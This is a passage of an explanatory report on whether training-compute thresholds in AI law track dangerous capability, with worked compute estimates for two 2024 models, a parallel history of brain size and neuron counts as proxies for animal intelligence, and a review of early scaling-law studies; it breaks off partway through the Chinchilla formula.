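# Are training compute and parameter counts adequate proxies for dangerous capability?

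## What size thresholds count and what they are meant to catch

Several governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) models by size. Developers whose models exceed a threshold must notify a regulator or test the models for dangerous abilities, requirements that mostly don't apply below it. The threshold is nearly always set in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25 operations. American rules set it at 10^26, which has emerged as a standard for extra scrutiny, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

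Legislators want to find the models that could help someone cause severe harm. That capability is hard to measure, so they use training compute, which is easy to measure, as a proxy. Whether the proxy is good enough depends partly on what a law does when a model crosses the threshold.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed scheme for combining them. During training, a computer runs text through the model as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that the prediction would have been slightly better. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers with fractional parts, and each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

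Legal thresholds are set in FLOP, the total number of operations used in training. This is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, operations per second, which chip makers use to measure speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that rate. One A100 would need about a thousand years to reach the European threshold, so developers use thousands of chips for a few months.

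For the transformer, the standard design for language models, a short formula gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations because the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the inputs to each layer as well as on the parameters, as explained in *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight coding model. The two forward operations and four backward operations add up to six per parameter for each token.

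The formula omits the computation needed to relate tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text but is usually small. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the shortcut with a fuller count for one large model and got 3.8 × 10^25 against 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6 percent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow the same shortcut for ordinary large models and a 30 percent error in a developer's estimate. A developer can also work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached.

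### Two models, worked through

Two models illustrate the arithmetic: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both companies published the figures the formula needs, Meta in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and DeepSeek in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Both models date from 2024, so they don't represent the current frontier.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | 6 × active parameters × tokens |
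|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama but used less than a tenth of the compute. Llama is a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, with most of its parameters in separate blocks called "experts". A small routing component selects which experts process each token. A typical layer has one expert that processes every token and 256 others, of which the router selects eight. The remaining 248 require no computation for that token. Only about 5.5 percent of the model's parameters are used for a given token, and N has to count only those. Erben and colleagues recommend this convention, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data,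 also follows it.

Which parameters are counted can decide whether a model crosses a legal threshold. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 operations, six times the European threshold, while the correct figure is 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek's hardware records confirm the smaller figure. The main training stage took 2.664 million chip-hours, so 3.3 × 10^24 operations works out at roughly 3.4 × 10^14 per chip per second. That is a believable rate for Nvidia's H800, a close relative of the H100, whose peak Erben and colleagues put near 10^15 at the usual precision. The larger figure would require about 6 × 10^15 per chip per second, well beyond what the H800 can do even at lower precision.

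Parameter counts mislead among dense models as well, since they leave out how much data the model was trained on. Among the models listed in *UberWeb*, one with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens used 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly eight times as much as one with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. The Commission's guidelines, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, justify using compute on the ground that it combines parameters and training examples in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

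Deciding which operations to count takes more judgement than multiplying the numbers. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission wants developers to include later rounds of training and the generation of private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a "teacher" model in distillation, where a new model learns from a stronger one's outputs. A small model can therefore gain ability from its teacher without the teacher's training compute counting towards its own total. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because later stages used little compute by comparison when they wrote, and partly because developers repeat those stages so often that constant re-measurement would be a burden.

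### From operations to harm

A dangerous capability is an ability that could materially help cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human direction. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that the leading companies' safety policies concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, persuasion and autonomous action. Many of these abilities overlap with useful ones. A model that helps chemists find medicines, for example, might also help someone find a toxin. This overlap is the main reason to expect danger to rise with size, since a developer who spends more to make a model generally useful will tend to make it more useful to people who want to cause harm too.

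The companies' policies tie safeguards to measured capabilities, while regulators have mostly relied on compute, a contrast that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also draws. Compute is practical for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* accepts that indexing rules to capabilities would be more direct, but points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. By then, thieves may have copied the model.

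The price of that early warning is distance from the thing that matters. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute predicts a model's error, error predicts capability, and capability predicts risk. Since the laws aim at a particular kind of capability, it helps to add a step:

training compute → prediction error → general capability → dangerous capability → risk

The best-measured relationship is between compute and prediction error, or loss, which measures how badly a model guesses the next token. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. But each curve belongs to a particular design, training method and supply of data, and a developer who improves any of these gets a lower loss for the same compute. On a standard collection of test text, DeepSeek measured 0.548 bits per byte for its own model and 0.542 for Llama 3.1 405B (lower is better),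 which is nearly equal even though the two models used very different amounts of compute. Compute is even less reliable for comparing language models with, say, image generators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from an expert group that advised the state's governor, notes that models for different media use vastly different amounts of compute.

Lower prediction error usually brings broader skill, though unevenly. Heim and Koessler cite tasks on which larger models did worse, though performance on some of them recovered with further scale. On other tasks they cite, ability seemed to appear suddenly, at least under pass-or-fail scoring. The two 2024 models had almost identical prediction error, but DeepSeek's scored 61.6 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems against Llama's 49.0, while Llama led by 56.8 to 51.3 on a hard reading-comprehension test. DeepSeek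 ran both tests itself. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single one. This should concern anyone relying on a threshold, because a dangerous capability is closer to a single task than to an average.

General skill and dangerous skill also don't always go together. A broadly able model may be poor at virology if its developer kept the relevant papers out of the training data, and a narrow model may be good at biology but useless for anything else. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models. They were unsure whether compute thresholds made sense for such tools, because there was little research on how the tools' performance grows with scale.

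Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and a model's abilities are only one of several inputs. Koessler and colleagues also include the number of people who want to misuse a model, their competence and willingness, and how well society has prepared. Risk also depends on whether those people can get access to the model. It can change even if the model doesn't, because an ability that is alarming on release may be less worrying once defenders have adapted to it.

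The correlation with compute weakens at each step of the chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four steps had a correlation of 0.8, that the relationships were linear, and that the deviations at each step were unrelated. The correlation between compute and dangerous capability would then be about 0.51, and between compute and risk about 0.41. The true values are unknown and surely differ from step to step, but a series of strong correlations can still produce a weak one overall. Even Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

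### How good the proxy has to be

A crude proxy may still be adequate for some purposes, but a threshold based on it can make two kinds of error. A miss is a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, and a false alarm is a harmless model that falls above it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Heim and Koessler judged in 2024 that the European threshold fell among the most advanced models of the day and that the American one was probably above every existing model. A threshold placed like the European one is therefore more prone to false alarms and less prone to misses than one placed like the American one.

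How serious each error is depends on what happens to models above the threshold. If five of a thousand models are dangerous, a threshold might flag thirty models, including four of the five. Suppose the law uses the threshold as a filter to decide which models developers must test. Developers then test 26 harmless models and clear them, which is a tolerable expense. The dangerous model below the threshold is a worse problem, because nobody is required to examine it. If the law instead used the threshold as a release rule, banning every model above it and permitting every model below it, it would keep 26 harmless models off the market and allow the release of a dangerous one, with no later step to correct either mistake. A release rule must therefore classify nearly every model correctly, whereas a filter can produce many false alarms as long as it misses few dangerous models.

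Other fields use filters of this sort. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set value and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. They want compute to serve as a similar first check, with capability tests then used to determine which safeguards a model needs. Koessler and colleagues say explicitly that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

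Researchers who disagree about compute thresholds mostly disagree about their use as a filter. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus: some researchers support the thresholds if governments design them well, some would use them only alongside closer measures of risk, and some would avoid them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the judgement of Sara Hooker, the best-known critic, that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The California group concluded that compute may work best as a cheap initial screen, if governments use it at all. *Beyond Training* (2026) also considers compute useful for initial screening, but objects that existing thresholds attach no duties to the computing a model does after training, which can also raise its abilities.

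People who agree on using compute as a filter can disagree about which models it should catch. Erben and colleagues would use it to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models at any time, because improving methods make it hard to tie a fixed number of operations to a fixed level of ability. The AI Act takes a similar approach, since its presumption concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. By that standard, the fiftieth most advanced model should fall below the threshold. But someone worried about biological weapons would want to catch that model if it could help a novice build one, however many stronger models exist. This second standard is harder to meet, and it gets harder over time, because an ability that once required a record-breaking training run can later appear in models far down the ranking.

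## How neuroscientists tested brain size as a measure of intelligence, 1973 to today

Biologists were judging ability by size long before AI regulators were. They use brain size to compare the intelligence of different species because it is much easier to measure than intelligence itself. For extinct animals they often have little other evidence, since a skull preserves the brain's volume but not its structure. In *Beyond Brain Size*, a 2018 review of the field, Logan, Avin and colleagues call brain size a useful starting point that many studies have wrongly treated as an end point. Over the past fifty years, researchers have proposed several replacements for brain size and compared each with what animals can do.

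### From brain mass to the encephalization quotient

Raw brain mass is a misleading measure of intelligence for very large animals. A human brain weighs about 1.35 kilograms, an African elephant's about 4.6 and a sperm whale's about 8, yet few biologists think elephants or whales are more intelligent than people. The usual explanation is that a larger body needs more brain to run it. According to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, elephants and whales devote more brain tissue to bodily functions.

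Dividing brain mass by body mass overrates the intelligence of very small animals. *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* gives a ratio of 1.86 percent for a man, 1.25 percent for a bottlenose dolphin and 0.4 percent for a chimpanzee, but 10 percent for a shrew. A 20-gram mouse with a 0.4-gram brain has a ratio of 2 percent, slightly above the man's. Body mass rises faster than brain mass from small mammals to large ones, so small animals have high ratios whatever their abilities.

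The neuroscientist Harry Jerison proposed a correction in *Evolution of the Brain and Intelligence* (1973). It compares each animal's brain with the brain of a typical mammal of the same body size. The result is the encephalization quotient, or EQ:

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

Both masses are in grams, and the denominator is the expected brain mass. An animal whose brain has the expected mass has an EQ of 1. The exponent is 2/3 because an animal's surface area scales with its volume to that power, which fits the idea that the brain has to serve the body's surface. Jerison assumed that brain tissue beyond the expected amount contained extra neurons, which the animal could use for harder mental tasks.

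Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, list brain volumes of 490 cubic centimetres for the gorilla and 67 for the capuchin, a small South American monkey. A cubic centimetre of brain weighs about a gram. With typical body masses, the formula gives these values:

| Animal | Body mass | Expected brain mass | Actual brain mass | EQ |
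|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65 kg | 194 g | 1,350 g | 7.0 |
| Capuchin monkey | 2.8 kg | 24 g | 67 g | 2.8 |
| Gorilla | 125 kg | 300 g | 490 g | 1.6 |
| Mouse | 20 g | 0.9 g | 0.4 g | 0.5 |

For the gorilla, 125,000 to the power 2/3 is 2,500, and multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain of 300 grams. EQ ranks humans first and moves the mouse to the bottom, which fixes the worst failure of the simple ratio. But it also ranks the capuchin well above the gorilla. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System* treats this pair as a standard counterexample, because the gorilla has greater cognitive ability despite its lower EQ.

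One problem is that EQ can change when the brain doesn't. If the 65-kilogram person in the table gained 25 kilograms, their EQ would fall from 7.0 to 5.6. *Embodied (Embrained?) Cognitive Evolution, at Last!*, Herculano-Houzel's 2018 commentary on the review by Logan and colleagues, objects that correcting for body mass raises the scores of small-bodied animals even though body size may have nothing to do with cognition. Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University whose group developed the main alternative to brain size, describes the correction as a rescue attempt that researchers adopted after the "vexing realization" that humans did not have the largest brain. If she is right, researchers chose EQ partly because it gave the answer they expected.

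The choice of exponent can also reverse the ranking. *A farewell to EQ* estimates the exponent from primate species in which males are much larger than females. If the two sexes are equally intelligent, the difference in their brain sizes shows how much extra brain a larger body needs. The result is about 0.27, far below 2/3. The gorilla in the table is about 45 times as heavy as the capuchin, and its brain is 7.4 times as large. With an exponent of 2/3, it would need a brain 12.6 times as large to match the capuchin's score, so it scores lower. With an exponent of 0.27, it would need a brain only 2.8 times as large, so it scores well above the capuchin.

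### Comparing the measures with behaviour

In 2006, Robert Deaner, a psychologist at Grand Valley State University, and colleagues in Zurich combined results from a broad range of cognitive tasks given to non-human primates. Some species consistently did better than others, so they gave each a general score. In 2007 they checked how well eight measures of brain size predicted that score. According to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, overall brain size predicted it well, but the measures that controlled for body size did not. The result held when they changed the statistical assumptions. The size of the whole brain also predicted the score as well as the size of the neocortex, the layered outer part that many researchers had expected to matter most.

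In primates, then, brain size alone predicted intelligence better than brain size corrected for body size. Deaner did not think this would hold everywhere, and he thought large bodies probably need at least some additional brain. He pointed out that without any correction, it would be puzzling that men have larger brains than women but show no consistent difference in IQ, and the large brains of elephants and whales would again be hard to explain. Later evidence on primates has mostly agreed with the 2007 result. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* reanalysed memory tests on 41 species and found a significant effect of brain size, although the memory scores were quite variable. The original project had examined 11 possible evolutionary pressures on memory and found that none correlated with it.

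In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, testing 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks (Beran, 2015, *The comparative science of "self-control"*). In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The experimenters then substituted a transparent tube. An animal failed the trial if it reached straight for the visible food and bumped into the wall. In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly found food in one container, then watched an experimenter move it to another. Searching the old container counted as an error.

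Great apes did best, and absolute brain size was the best predictor of performance across all the species. Brain size relative to body size had no significant effect overall, though it predicted performance among primates, less strongly than absolute size. Most of the evidence for a general law came from primates, which made up 23 of the 36 species; only seven were birds. According to *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, MacLean's own analysis found a significant correlation between brain size and self-control only among monkeys and apes (p < 0.01), with no sign of one among the other mammals (p = 0.71).

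Kabadayi and colleagues then tested the prediction on corvids, the family that includes crows, where it looked most likely to fail because these birds have small brains but behave very flexibly. The researchers followed MacLean's procedure and gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten jackdaws and ten New Caledonian crows, with ten trials for each bird. The table compares the birds' scores with some of MacLean's.

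| Species | Correct trials | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 cm³ |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 cm³ |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 cm³ |
| Capuchin monkey | 96% | 67 cm³ |
| Coyote | 95% | 85 cm³ |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 cm³ |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 cm³ |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89 cm³ |
| Gray wolf | 77% | 127 cm³ |
| Western scrub jay | 77% | 2.9 cm³ |

The ravens matched the chimpanzees, although their brains are about one twenty-sixth the size. The jackdaws outscored the gorillas, whose brains are 94 times as large. Brain size can be a misleading measure even between close relatives. The coyote scored 18 percentage points higher than the wolf, with a brain a third smaller.

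Among the ten bird species with results, absolute brain size predicted scores well, and better than brain size adjusted for body size. Larger brains also went with better scores among monkeys and apes, but the relationship did not hold when the researchers compared birds with apes. A line fitted to the primates and extended to the raven would have predicted a poor score.

Different measures of brain size predict different behaviours. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* reports that birds' rates of innovation and tool use rise with brain size relative to body size, but not with absolute brain size. Ostriches, emus and turkeys, for example, have fairly large brains because they are large birds, but they innovate little. A review, *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, reports that relative brain size predicted success at solving a problem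 in 39 species of carnivorous mammal. Whether absolute or relative size is the better predictor depends on the animals and the task, and the review calls the idea that brain size predicts cognitive ability "highly controversial".

### Counting neurons

These contradictions may have arisen because every measure of size was a proxy for something else. Herculano-Houzel argues that researchers had assumed, at first openly and later without noticing, that a brain's volume showed how many neurons it contained. That assumption had already led to conflicting conclusions from the same data on mammals. One group used volume and concluded that the cerebral cortex comes to dominate larger brains. Another researcher used surface area and concluded that the cortex and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, gain processing capacity together. When Herculano-Houzel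 and her collaborators counted neurons, they found that the two structures do gain neurons together, but that neither volume nor area gives a reliable count.

To estimate the number of cells in a brain, researchers used to cut it into thin slices, count the cells in samples under a microscope and extrapolate. Scientific American's *Bird Brains Have as Many Neurons as Some Primates* reports that doing this for an entire brain took a huge amount of time and carried a high risk of human error. In 2005, Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced a simpler technique, the isotropic fractionator. It destroys the brain's structure, so the uneven distribution of neurons is no longer a problem.

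The researchers harden the brain with a preservative and cut it into the regions they want to compare. They grind each region in a detergent solution, which breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei gives the number of cells. The researchers stain the nuclei with a fluorescent dye that binds to DNA and stir the liquid to spread them evenly. They then count the nuclei in a few tiny samples and scale up to the whole volume. To find what share of the cells are neurons, they add an antibody that attaches to a protein found in the nuclei of neurons.

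Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10-microlitre sample contains 2,000 nuclei on average and the whole suspension is 200 millilitres. The suspension is 20,000 times as large as the sample, so it contains 40 million nuclei. If half of them carry the neuronal marker, the region had 20 million neurons. The error is typically around 5 percent, so neuron counts are less precise than measurements of brain size, but Herculano-Houzel considers them far more relevant.

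The counts showed that neuron density changes with brain size differently in rodents and primates. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so each gram of tissue holds fewer of them. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), Herculano-Houzel calculated that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. A primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as heavy, because the neurons stay roughly the same size. A monkey's brain can therefore have far more neurons than a large rodent's brain of the same weight.

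Birds pack their neurons even more densely. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted neurons in 28 species and found that parrots and songbirds (which include crows) have on average twice as many as primates with brains of the same mass. Whole brains contained 136 million to 2.17 billion neurons in songbirds and 227 million to 3.14 billion in parrots. Lewis (2016), in *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, gives the same ranges but for the forebrain alone. Flight probably favoured light brains, according to the University of Vienna's *Birds Pack More Neurons into Smaller Brains*. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, which covers 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals, finds that larger brains generally have fewer neurons per gram.

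The elephant shows why where neurons are matters as well as how many there are. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a figure that *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* also cites. In 2014 Herculano-Houzel's group counted 257 billion, three times as many, in the brain of one African elephant, but about 251 billion were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cerebral cortex was roughly twice as heavy as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex.

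Herculano-Houzel concludes that the absolute number of cortical neurons is the best available predictor of differences in cognitive performance between species. In birds, the corresponding region is the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. She notes that crows and large parrots have as many neurons there as macaques have in the cortex, which would help explain why such small brains support such flexible behaviour.

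Neuron number only partly solves the puzzle that Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, drew from the raven experiment. If ravens and macaques have similar numbers of neurons in the relevant region, they should get similar scores. But on the cylinder task the ravens scored 100 percent and the macaques 80. The ravens tied with chimpanzees, whose cortex has several times as many neurons as a macaque's. Some of this may be due to the test, since no species can score above 100 percent and the task cannot distinguish between species that find it easy.

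Better evidence came in 2022 from behaviour in the wild. Biologists combined neuron counts for 111 bird species with a database of more than 4,400 published reports of birds eating a new food or using a new feeding technique. They left out owls, which are hard to watch at night, and adjusted for how much researchers had studied each species, since ornithologists notice more new behaviour in the birds they watch most. Species with more neurons in the pallium innovated more often. The number of neurons in the brainstem, which is less involved in cognition, predicted innovation less well.

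The 2022 results also suggest why absolute and relative brain size each had supporters. When a bird lineage gains many pallial neurons, its brain becomes larger both in grams and in proportion to its body, so both measures partly reflect the same change. The more innovative species had more neurons in total but fewer per gram, because density falls as bird brains grow. Packing density alone was therefore a poor guide to innovation.

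### Disputes over the new measure

In 2014 Mortensen and colleagues used the older method of sampling slices to estimate that the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, contains 37.2 billion neurons, more than twice the human figure of about 16 billion. Herculano-Houzel nevertheless wrote in 2018 that humans have the most cortical neurons of any animal. If the whale estimate is correct, either pilot whales are much more intelligent than anyone has shown or cortical neuron number fails as a measure of intelligence among the largest brains, as brain mass did. Counting the same species' neurons with the isotropic fractionator would help to show whether the whale's higher count is real or results from the difference in methods.

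Logan and colleagues doubt that any single number is an adequate proxy for intelligence. They list nine assumptions behind comparisons of brain size and cognition, including that brain regions grow in step with the whole, that brain size tracks neuron number and that behaviour unambiguously reveals cognitive ability. Evidence already contradicts many of these assumptions. In *Ingredients for Understanding Brain and Behavioral Evolution*, their reply to Herculano-Houzel, Montgomery, Currie and colleagues, they welcome neuron counts as an improvement but call the search for a "best" predictor mistaken, because different behaviours may depend on different parts of the brain and a single scale tends to rank species by their similarity to humans. They also point out that the cortex and the cerebellum gain neurons together, so an analysis of the cortex alone may credit it with some of the cerebellum's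 contribution.

Their most damaging objection concerns the behavioural data. Herculano-Houzel's case for cortical neurons rested on MacLean's self-control scores, so it depends on how well those tests measured self-control. Several findings suggest that the cylinder task also measures other things. Kabadayi and colleagues reanalysed MacLean's bird data and found that four of the seven species improved significantly over their ten trials, which suggests that they were still learning how transparent surfaces work. The ravens, jackdaws and crows had been around transparent objects since they were young. Some of the crows' failures also looked more like curiosity than impulse, because the birds nudged the tube or explored how it was attached.

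The size of the cylinder also affects the results. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, found that domestic cats could match apes and corvids on large cylinders but succeeded much less often on small ones. A researcher who used only small cylinders would have concluded that cats were impulsive. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor?* raises a similar doubt about testing parrots, which can turn down an immediate reward and wait for a better one. Beran and Kabadayi's group both argue that psychologists normally use "self-control" to mean this kind of waiting, and that avoiding a transparent wall is a simpler skill.

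A-not-B has even more serious problems. *Self-control has a social role in primates* uses MacLean's results on that task to argue that only monkeys and apes can suppress a habitual response, because no other group scored better than chance. The ravens' perfect cylinder scores suggest otherwise. Kabadayi and colleagues had left A-not-B out of their own study because each animal had only one trial and MacLean's version included a third container that had never held food. As they understood it, searching that container counted as a failure of self-control, even though the animal had formed no habit of looking there. New Caledonian crows also did significantly better on the task after training in following human hands, so without that training they would have seemed to lack an ability they had.

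Counting innovations in the wild avoids artificial apparatus, but it is still a proxy. When Logan tried to count innovations by New Caledonian crows, many turned out to be routine behaviors that observers hadn't seen before. The review also found that a species' innovation rate did not consistently match the flexibility of individual birds in experiments. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* reports tests on 203 birds from 15 songbird species. Species that were better at extracting food from puzzles had larger brains and invented more feeding techniques in the wild. Scores on self-control and two learning tasks were not related to brain size or innovation. This supports innovation as a measure of problem-solving and weakens the case for ranking species by the cylinder task.

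### Lessons for measuring AI models

Logan and colleagues draw a comparison with AI, noting that a program for playing Go may improve with more hardware, but may improve even more with a better algorithm on the same hardware. They wanted to show that a larger brain need not be more capable. They were not writing about AI regulation, so the lessons below for compute thresholds are this report's inferences from the animal research.

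A correlation found within one group may not hold between groups. Brain size predicted intelligence fairly well among primates and among birds, but failed badly when researchers compared a raven with a chimpanzee. A threshold based on brain volume would miss the raven and wrongly flag the elephant. Training compute could have the same limitation. It may rank language models with similar designs and training methods quite well, yet be a poor guide to how a conventional language model compares with one trained by a much more efficient method, or with a specialised biological tool.

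It also helps to count the right thing. Elephants have more neurons than humans in the whole brain but fewer in the cortex. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3's training compute comes out above the European threshold if all its parameters are counted and below it if only the active ones are. Even a better unit can be incomplete. Herculano-Houzel stresses that two animals with the same number of neurons can differ greatly in what they can do because of practice and experience. Two models with the same number of parameters can likewise differ because of their training, and training compute captures only part of that difference because it doesn't measure data quality.

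The formulas with exponents of 2/3 and 0.27 are equally easy to calculate, but they rank the gorilla and the capuchin in opposite orders. Only observations of behaviour gave biologists a reason to prefer one. Any replacement for training compute should likewise be checked against what models can do, on the abilities the law is concerned with. The crow and cat examples show that a badly designed test can hide an ability, and tests of AI models carry the same risk.

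Regulators have an advantage over biologists because AI models are easier to test than animals. A raven cannot write out its reasoning, and no single task suits a whale and a jackdaw equally well. A developer can copy a model, give every copy the same questions, and repeat the test thousands of times with different instructions and tools. The developer can also test a dangerous ability directly, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, with less need to infer it from a general score. But these tests are possible only once the model exists. Before training, a regulator is more like a palaeontologist who relies on the brain volume of a skull because there is no living animal to test.

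Developers can also change their behavior in response to a compute threshold, whereas animals don't evolve in response to biologists' published correlations. A developer who knows where the threshold lies can choose a more efficient design, or move some of the work into stages that the law doesn't count. Even if compute had tracked dangerous capability perfectly before a law adopted it as a measure, the law would give developers a reason to increase capability without increasing the compute it counts.

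## From parameter counts to training compute, 2018 to 2022

Between 2018 and 2022, people usually judged how powerful a language model was by its parameter count. OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million parameters in 2018, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. By late 2021, Microsoft and Nvidia had built MT-NLG, which had 530 billion parameters, more than 4,000 times as many as the first GPT. Developers published these numbers, and models with more parameters usually performed better.

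Parameter counts worked better as a proxy in this period partly because developers held the amount of data nearly constant. GPT-3, MT-NLG and Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, all trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens. With the same data, compute rises in proportion to parameters, so ranking these dense models by parameters also ranked them by compute. Parameter count would fail as a proxy once developers varied the amount of data.

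### How error falls with scale

The scientific case for very large models came from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, then measured the loss on text the models had not seen. Loss followed a power law in parameters (N), training tokens (D) and compute (C), as long as the other quantities weren't holding the model back:

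loss ∝ N^(−0.076)

loss ∝ D^(−0.095)

loss ∝ C^(−0.050)

Under a power law, every doubling cuts the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters cuts it by about 5 percent, doubling the data by about 6 percent, and doubling the compute by about 3 percent. The shape of the model hardly mattered. A model with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a similarly sized model with 48 layers.

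The compute law assumes that the developer divides the budget well between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues thought most of any increase should go into parameters, because larger models learn more from each token. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much data. Other developers took a similar approach, which is why parameter counts rose so fast while training datasets stayed near 300 billion tokens.

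Kaplan and colleagues admitted they had no solid theory of why the curves took this form, and so no good way to tell when to trust them. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls the reason unclear. Their equations also began to contradict each other at around 9 × 10^23 FLOP, because the recommended amount of training data grew too slowly to support the predicted improvement. Kaplan and colleagues speculated that language models might reach their best possible performance near that point, give or take a factor of ten. Llama 3.1 405B later used more than 40 times as much compute, and models have kept improving since.

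### The Chinchilla study

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked again at how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and training data. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split in three ways.

The most direct method was to compare runs at equal compute. For each of nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the researchers trained models of many sizes, adjusting the number of tokens so that every run used the same amount of compute. Very small models had too few parameters to make full use of the large amount of text they processed, while very large ones used up the budget before they had seen enough text. On a graph of final loss against model size, each budget therefore produced a U-shaped curve. The researchers fitted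 a parabola to each curve to find the best size, then measured how that size changed as the budget grew. The best size rose as C^0.49, where C is training compute, and the best number of tokens rose as C^0.51. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore use a model about three times as large and about three times as much data.

Another method used the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute, and gave exponents of 0.50 for both. The team also compared Kaplan's formula with their own at 10^21 FLOP, where Kaplan's gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters and their own gave 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one had the lower final loss.

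Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their result and that of Kaplan and colleagues mainly to the learning-rate schedule, which makes a training program's adjustments smaller as training goes on. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to and contributed to the preference for large models. Later studies, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews, also examined Kaplan's decision not to count the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers and make up a large share of a very small model.

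The third method fitted a formula to all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

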